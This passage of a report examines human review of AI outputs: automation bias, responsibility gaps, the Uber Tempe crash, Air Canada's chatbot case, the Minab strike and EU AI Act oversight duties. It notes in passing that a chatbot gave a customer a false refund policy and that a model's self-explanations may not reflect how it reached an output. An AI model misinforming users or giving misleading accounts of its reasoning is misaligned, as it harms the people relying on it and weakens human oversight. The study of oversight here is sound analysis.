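| One reviewer | 1.98% |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn the AI | 2.45% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn it | 1.51% |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 1.03% |

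When two people review an AI's outputs, letting either one overturn the AI makes the results worse, because together they overturn nearly twice as many correct outputs as one reviewer would. Getting a third opinion on disputed cases nearly halves the error rate, and few cases need one.

Two reviewers' mistakes are related in practice because both see the same persuasive AI output. In a flight simulation published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they also found a risk that two designated overseers would each count on the other. Two reviewers should therefore work separately, and ideally one should not see the AI's answer.

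#### Warnings and withheld outputs

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

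This is among the better evidence for any remedy because it comes from a randomised trial, though the trial does not show which part of the warning worked. The lights may also work less well in a hospital, where all four models will share some errors. A green light on a shared error would make the reviewer more confident in a wrong answer.

A stronger version is to hide doubtful outputs altogether. The researchers in the knee study estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis where it was more likely to mislead than to help would have cut cases of automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this from existing readings and did not test it on new ones. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a simulation, found that hiding outputs helped when people were better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better. Deciding whether to hide outputs therefore requires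 the same measurements as setting a threshold for abstention.

There is less evidence that training reviewers or urging them to be careful works. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that it could help to show users the probability of each output, teach them how the system reasons and make them feel accountable. These ideas are reasonable, but the clinicians in the knee study still followed wrong advice when they saw a confidence level with each diagnosis, as did the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training.

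### The charge of false comfort

Green's main objection to mandatory human review is that it can do harm even when the reviewer does nothing wrong. A legislature that would have rejected a faulty system accepts it because a person will check the outputs. If that person cannot catch the errors, the public gets the faulty system without the protection, and the reviewer may be blamed. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warned that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

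Human review also reassures the people affected by the decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, explains that people may trust a use of AI more if they believe a human can prevent bad outcomes. They also tend to think a person will consider their circumstances and might be persuaded to change a decision. That trust is misplaced if the reviewer has only three minutes and a score to work from.

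Human review can still be useful even though it sometimes fails. An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine gives examples of people correcting machines, such as drivers who take over from an autonomous car and British child welfare workers who overrule bad algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with explanations and repeated practice. The article proposes making tests of human oversight compulsory under the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively.

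Most large deployers have the resources to run such a test. The deployer takes past cases with known answers and has some reviewers decide them alone and others with the AI's output. It then compares both groups' results with the AI's own. To estimate a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points, it needs reviewers' decisions on roughly 100 AI errors. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, finding 100 different errors would require about 5,000 cases, but the deployer can take them from its audit records and mix them with correct outputs. Errors should be fairly rare in the mix, since reviewers who expect them will catch more than they would in ordinary work.

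The reply is weaker for predictions that nobody can verify, such as whether a rejected tenant would have paid the rent. It is also weaker when a legislature or company wants reassurance without doing the test.

Green would keep human review but require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had seen the justification and a democratic body had approved it. The agency would bear the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence about review would count against using the algorithm. These requirements would cause delay, which the expected-cost comparison has to include when the existing process is also making serious errors.

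## Who answers for an AI output

A reviewer who misses an AI error often takes the blame. Whether that is fair depends partly on what people mean by "responsible". The word has at least four senses, and the responsible party can differ for each.

Suppose a patient with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray. An AI system marks the image as normal, and a radiologist looks at it briefly and agrees. Ten months later, another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread. The tumour was visible on the first image, partly hidden behind the heart.

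*Causal responsibility* belongs to everyone and everything that contributed to the missed diagnosis. That includes the software, the radiologist and perhaps the technician who positioned the patient, even if the technician did the job perfectly.

*Moral responsibility* for a harm means deserving blame for it. A person normally deserves blame only if they knew, or should have known, what might go wrong and could have acted differently. A radiologist who missed a tumour because they barely looked at the image in order to leave early deserves blame, but one who missed it after examining the image carefully may not.

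*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to a person or body that can impose consequences, such as a court, a board or a professional regulator. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls this person or body a forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The head of radiology can be accountable to the hospital's board without having seen the image, and the board may decide that the head did nothing wrong.

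*Liability* can fall on someone who deserves no blame. In many countries, an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so a hospital may owe a patient compensation even if its managers made no mistake.

The rule that a person must answer for an AI output is mainly about accountability. An organisation can follow it even when nobody deserves blame.

### The argument for human accountability

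The argument behind the rule is short:

1. When a use of AI does serious harm, someone must answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot, because it cannot explain itself under threat of a sanction or compensate anyone.
3. Therefore, a person or an organisation must.

When a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, people expect someone to answer for it, as they would not for a lightning strike, because the hospital chose to use the system. The patient usually had no say in that choice and has a claim to an explanation. The hospital also needs one to prevent the same error from happening again.

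Compensation supports the first premise less than it seems to, because a country can pay victims without finding anyone at fault. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974 and mostly bars injured people from suing. An insurance fund could pay the patient in the same way, but the patient would not learn from the payment why nobody saw the tumour.

The claim that an AI system cannot answer for harm rests partly on facts about machines and partly on law. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its output, but the explanation may not describe how the model produced the output. The model has no money or career to lose if the explanation is false, and switching it off mostly punishes its owner.

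The law could allow an AI system to own money and owe damages, as it already allows a company to do. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one. The risk is that a provider would put a small sum in the system's name and leave victims to claim against that.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

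Even if someone must answer for an AI output and the machine cannot, there may be no person we can fairly hold responsible, as the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do so, and so can an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that learns forms its own rules from data, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. It would then be unjust to blame either of them, and there is no one else to blame.

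Matthias sets a demanding standard for control. A dog owner can't predict every bite, but can decide whether to let the dog off its lead in a playground. Similarly, a provider that can't predict an output can still decide how much to test the system, and a hospital can decide whether to let it clear X-rays. Either can be to blame for what it decides. A gap in responsibility remains if everyone took reasonable care and the system still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

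Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that this is only one of four problems. The missed tumour could involve any of them:

- *A culpability gap.* Nobody deserves blame, because nobody had enough knowledge or control.
- *A moral accountability gap.* The radiologist cannot give the patient a reason for the result, because nobody can say why the system marked the image as normal.
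- *A public accountability gap.* The health ministry asks a public hospital for an explanation, and the hospital cannot get one from the provider.
- *An active responsibility gap.* Engineers and managers never realised that preventing this kind of error was part of their job.

Only the culpability gap can be impossible to close. Better records, stronger contracts and clearer job descriptions can narrow the other three, but only if they are in place before the harm occurs.

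Another difficulty, older than AI, is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the *problem of many hands* in 1980: so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody can tell who is responsible for the result. The missed tumour might involve a team that labelled training images, another that set the alert threshold, a purchasing committee and a manager who drew up the rota. Each may have made a small, defensible choice. This differs from Matthias's gap because many people may be at fault, but each person's share is too small or too well hidden for anyone to be held responsible.

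Some philosophers deny that AI creates a special responsibility gap. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI systems. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), doubts that a gap would matter much if it existed. People already live with accidents for which nobody is to blame, and the law can still make someone pay for them.

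The sceptics seem right about payment, and their view fits a single unforeseeable error well. It is less reassuring if an organisation can arrange its work so that errors are never anyone's fault. The argument for human accountability is therefore still a good reason to decide in advance who will have to explain what happened, put it right and pay, even though it does not show that somebody always deserves blame.

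### The moral crumple zone

Choosing the wrong person to answer for an AI output can be worse than choosing nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can protect an automated system the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and the system and its makers keep their reputation.

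The best-known example is a fatal crash during a test of self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the system treated her as a new object and ignored her previous positions, so it never recognized that she was crossing.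 Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to leave emergency braking to the operator if a crash had become unavoidable. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

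Through its earlier decisions, Uber had left Vasquez as almost the only protection against a crash. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo suggest that the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In late 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The company had no safety division. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the video of Vasquez at work.

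Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. A television show had been streaming to her account for the entire trip, so attention fading after a long watch does not fully explain her distraction. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone.

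The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Prosecutors nevertheless declined to charge Uber, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

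Tempe is therefore an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and a clear duty to watch the road. But she could not turn Volvo's automatic braking back on, put a second operator in the car or change how the software treated pedestrians. Only she was convicted of a crime, although Uber controlled most of the ways to prevent another crash. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and reprogrammed its own system to expect pedestrians anywhere on the road.

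### What a person needs in order to answer

The case suggests that a person needs knowledge, authority and resources to answer for an outcome, much as they do to review an output well. Knowledge lets them explain what happened, authority lets them change or stop the system to prevent a repeat, and resources (time, staff and money) let them check outputs and repair harm. The public can still direct its anger at someone who lacks these, but punishing that person explains little and changes nothing in the system.

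People should therefore answer for what they could know about and had the authority and resources to change. An organisation that keeps the knowledge, authority and resources to itself should not be able to pass accountability to somebody else.

Finding out what caused an AI error often depends on records. The trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the model. A slower driver would have had no way to show that the truck had failed. Ståhl and Romani want accountability to stay with those who design, make and deploy such systems. They are right that a worker cannot contest the blame without records. But as union leaders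 they would be expected to favour workers, and their rule goes too far if it excuses a driver who disables a working alarm.

It is almost never fair to hold someone accountable for an AI output they reviewed in name only. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term for advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing that the human has any effect. They suggest asking what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening changes anything. These questions are also a quick test of whether it is fair to hold that person accountable.

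### A named owner or the whole organisation

Organisations can respond to the problem of many hands by putting one person's name on each output. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposal for teams that work with AI, sets an absolute rule that no AI output may leave the team or inform a decision unless a named person has accepted accountability for it. Bara argues that if a "process" is accountable instead, nobody has enough reason to keep the checks going.

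The owner does not have to read every output. HAIF has four levels of autonomy, from AI that assists a person to AI that works alone within set limits. At the third level, the team checks only a sample of outputs, starting at 20%. Suppose the AI produces 500 outputs a week and 1% are wrong. A 20% sample will contain about one of the five errors, and the other four will go out unread. The owner can reasonably answer for whether the sample was large enough, whether somebody examined it properly, and what the team did when it found the first error, but not for each unread error as if they had approved it.

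HAIF partly protects the owner from becoming a crumple zone by giving them some resources and authority. Teams have to set aside time for checking, and if they do not have enough, they must change the plan rather than the checks. Raising the AI's autonomy takes several successful work cycles, but any team member can lower it without approval. Bara admits that an organisation that always puts deadlines first will get around these rules. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field, and it does not cover chains of AI agents that delegate work to one another.

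Software developers seem to like having a named owner. In the study by Choudhuri and colleagues, one guideline would stop AI from making emergency decisions or contacting stakeholders on its own, and 84% of the developers who gave a clear answer wanted to adopt it. They said they would apply it by making a person accountable for emergency decisions and for messages sent under that person's name. One quoted the line from an old slide that a computer can never be held accountable. At most 84 people rated the guideline, and their wanting to adopt it is not evidence that it works.

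The same developers disagreed about whether to label AI-written code. Supporters thought that reviewers examine code better if they know where it came from. One opponent feared that labels would weaken ownership by inviting the excuse "not my fault, AI wrote that!" Among developers with more AI experience, 78% were willing to adopt labelling, compared with 86% of the others. A team could address both sides' concerns by recording that an AI wrote the code and which developer answers for it.

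Organisational accountability has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to individual accountability. A hospital can pay a large claim, replace its software and still answer questions after the radiologist has retired. But it can also apologise in general terms while everyone inside it assumes the mistake was somebody else's. Bovens distinguishes several ways a forum can deal with this, including holding the organisation to account as a single body and holding each individual to account for their own part.

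It makes sense to hold both the organisation and individuals accountable. The organisation should answer to outsiders for the whole outcome, because a patient cannot be expected to find out which committee chose the alert threshold. Inside the organisation, a named person should answer for each decision and check. A barrister or sole practitioner, by contrast, signs personally and controls the entire document, which is partly why courts have felt able to fine individual lawyers for invented citations.

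### Dividing the duties for the missed tumour

Suppose an inquiry into the missed tumour finds the following. The provider's tests showed that the system missed 30% of tumours behind the heart, compared with 8% elsewhere, but the provider reported this only in a technical annex. The hospital received the annex but did not tell its radiologists about the difference, and it never audited the images the system had marked as normal. A department manager had doubled the radiologists' quota from 120 to 240 images in a six-hour shift, which cut the time for each image from three minutes to 90 seconds. The radiologist knew this was too little time and had not complained.

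| | What they knew or could find out | What they could change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weakness behind the heart | The model and its on-screen warnings | Leaving the weakness in an annex |
| Deployer (the hospital) | The annex and the hospital's own results | Whether and how to use the system | Not passing on the warning, and not auditing |
| Manager | The workload and the error reports | The quota and the rota | Halving the reading time without checking the effect |
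| Reviewer (the radiologist) | What the image showed, and how rushed the work was | The finding for this patient | The quality of a 90-second reading, and not reporting the lack of time |

Accountability would shift if the facts were slightly different. If the hospital had passed on the warning and kept the three-minute reading time, the radiologist would have had the knowledge and time to check behind the heart, and would be much more accountable. If the provider had concealed its test results, it would be the most accountable, though the hospital would still have to explain why it never checked a sample of its own images.

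One party's duty does not reduce another's. The radiologist has the same duty to explain the reading even if the provider has to explain the annex. Compensation, however, has to be divided between those responsible, because the patient should receive it only once. The provider and hospital can agree on the division in their contract, but that should not affect the patient's claim.

The radiologist's silence about the workload is the hardest part to judge. If the radiologist could have reported the problem safely, they should have done so. If the last person to complain had lost their job, though, the radiologist could not safely use their formal authority to speak up.

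### What courts and legislatures have done

The argument that an AI system should answer for itself has already come up in a real case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

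In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it treats a chatbot's statements as those of the company that deploys it. Customers have no practical way to check one part of a company's website against another.

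California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as another defendant or the user, was partly at fault.

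In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the company and the user of its Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The Tesla hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

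The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention by exaggerating what Autopilot could do. They also argued that the system was defective because it failed to recognise the parked car and brake. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury found that both a defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

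Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla says McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict thrown out, lists the appeal as pending.

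Whatever the appeals court decides, this civil case reached a party that the criminal case in Tempe did not. Both drivers were looking away from the road, but a civil court can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty.

Dividing the cost of harm between parties can weaken their incentive to prevent it. Suppose a software change would cost a provider €300,000 and prevent €600,000 of harm. If the provider expects to pay for a third of the harm, the change saves it only €200,000, leaving it €100,000 worse off. Punitive damages can correct this, but they can also be too high and discourage useful products, which is the three states' main objection.

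The European Union has chosen a different rule in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown it to be likely. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which helps when only the manufacturer has the relevant information.

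Someone else's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The patient with the missed tumour could claim the full loss from the provider even if the radiologist was negligent, and the provider could then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The patient would still have to show that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed tumour is not enough to show this, because every diagnostic system misses some. A known weakness that the provider mentioned only in an annex would be much better evidence.

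The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it does not help people when an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan or a job. It also leaves claims against a careless deployer to national law.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier by helping people prove that somebody's fault had led to a harmful AI output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Wilson and colleagues recount that citizens' groups had already criticised the draft for protecting commercial secrets and leaving victims with too much to prove. The draft also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to claim that they had a human in the loop.

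### The strike on the school in Minab

A much harder case arose in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, when an air strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* article of November 2026, reports these facts and says the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

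The cause of the strike is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

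The pace of the strikes is only weak evidence that the review was rushed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel could each have spent almost half an hour on a target. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier. Judging the review of this target requires knowing how long somebody spent on it and what evidence they saw, and neither is public.

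Different people would have to answer for each of the reported causes, and more than one cause could be true. If the intelligence was out of date, the main failure may lie with whoever had to keep it current, and the same strike could have happened without AI. If somebody ignored a warning, that person had the knowledge and perhaps the authority to stop the attack. If Maven presented old information as current, its developers and the officials who tested and approved it have more to explain.

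An officer who approved the strike would be accountable for that decision in every version, but might deserve little blame if the file looked recent and showed no sign of a school. Saying that "a human makes the final decision" does not settle who is to blame, because it identifies the person closest to the decision without showing what that person could have known. It could lead to another moral crumple zone, with a junior officer taking the blame for a database and a schedule that others controlled.

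The families have little chance of winning compensation in court, because American law bars most claims against the government over combat abroad. The Pentagon can still answer for the strike without first deciding who was to blame. It chose the system, set the pace and approved the targets. It also holds the records that would show whether the error came from the data, the software or the people who relied on them.

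## What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns much of this guidance into law. It binds organisations, including foreign ones, that sell or use AI systems in the EU. It exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like Maven.

Most of the Act's duties for high-stakes uses do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows what the regulation added and deleted.

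### Banned practices

Article 5 bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
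- inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

Most of these bans have little to do with errors. For example, a social score would be illegal even if it measured everyone's behaviour perfectly. The newest ban is closer to the guidance's rule against use. A company may not sell an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can predictably get the banned images from it. The company therefore has to look for this particular failure and reduce it before release.

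### Two routes to the high-risk category

The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The product route covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The X-ray software that missed the tumour would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift does not count, unless its failure could hurt someone.

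The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count, such as scoring exams or assessing asylum applications.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in manuals, contracts and advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that a provider cannot avoid this classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot counts as high-risk. A usage policy like Anthropic's, which allows candidate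 ranking after human review, arguably does not exclude that use.

The European Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version had apparently not come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

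### Exceptions, and why human review is not one

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
- It finds patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
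- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance, health or reliability. Most tools that score individuals therefore don't qualify for an exception.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies. It has to document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a shorter form.

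Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt an AI system from the Act's heaviest duties. According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification". It matters only as evidence that the system does one of the four exempt tasks. If human review were enough, almost any provider could avoid those duties by telling users in the manual to check the output.

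The draft also treats the parts of a tool as one system if together they influence a decision about someone, so providers can't make a tool look harmless by splitting it up. A task is preparatory only if it has very little influence on the assessment that follows. In the earlier example, where a manager refuses a disability benefit after reading only an AI summary, the summary would probably fail this test, although Anthropic's policy might treat it as an internal draft.

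### The three rules in the Act

| Rule | Article | Main duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | 5 | Avoid the banned practices | Provider and deployer |
| | 9 | Identify and reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable | Provider |
| | 27 | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers |
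| Inspection | 12 | Build in automatic logs | Provider |
| | 13 | State the system's accuracy, limits and known risks in its instructions | Provider |
| | 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness | Provider |
| | 26 | Monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend use if it presents a risk | Deployer |
| | 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Provider |
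| | 73 | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Provider |
| Human accountability | 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider |
| | 26 | Assign capable overseers, and tell people when a system helps to decide about them | Deployer |
| | 86 | Explain an adverse decision to the person affected | Deployer |

Article 9 is the Act's closest equivalent to the expected-cost comparison. The provider has to test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the provider judging it earns money from selling the system. Article 9 also does not require the provider to compare the system with the process it would replace, so a provider could comply with a system that does more harm than the caseworkers did.

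Article 27 requires deployers to describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. They have to send the results of this assessment to a public authority but do not need its approval. Green's proposal was stricter because it would have barred an agency from using an algorithm until a democratic body had approved it.

The Act places its duties on organisations and does not make the reviewer personally liable. Article 17 does require the provider to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, which is similar to naming owners in Bara's framework.

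### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The provider must make each one possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support needed to do them.

| Ability | What the provider owes | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Clear instructions, including known weaknesses, and a way to monitor the system | Training, and monitoring that follows the instructions |
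| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | A design and warnings that discourage uncritical acceptance | Training, and arguably enough time for each case |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what each score or category means | An overseer who knows the field |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | Controls that allow this | Authority to use them |
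| (e) Stop the system | A stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state | Authority to use it, and another way to get the work done |

These abilities cover two of the five conditions for effective review, knowledge and authority, and part of a third, information. They do not cover time or motivation, although a court could read "support" in Article 26 as including time. The duty on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only awareness. The clinicians in the knee study followed many of the AI's mistakes even though they had been warned about them.

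Article 14(5) also forbids anyone from acting on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example from a camera, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false match in a hundred will get through. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

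### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The AI Act applies alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

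The word "solely" seemed to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on each refusal. In December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender had refused the loan. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency, which knew how the score worked, would not officially have made a decision, and the applicant could have been left to deal with a lender that did not know.

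In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated decision, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In a separate package in November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies rely on the article's contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

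Human involvement therefore has different effects under the two laws. Adding a reviewer never takes a system out of the Act's high-risk category, but Article 22 may not apply if the reviewer really makes the decision. The GDPR also covers simpler software than the Act does. A scheme like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed rule, would probably not count as AI under the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. In Europe, such a scheme would still have to comply with Article 22.

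### One CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company with 60 employees and a yearly turnover of €12 million launches a CV-screening tool in January 2028. The tool works much like those described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). It extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers to compare with the job description, scores the match and ranks the applicants. Some of these steps use another company's language model. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €400 million uses the tool to hire a depot manager. The chain receives 400 applications, and its recruiter reads the 20 that rank highest.

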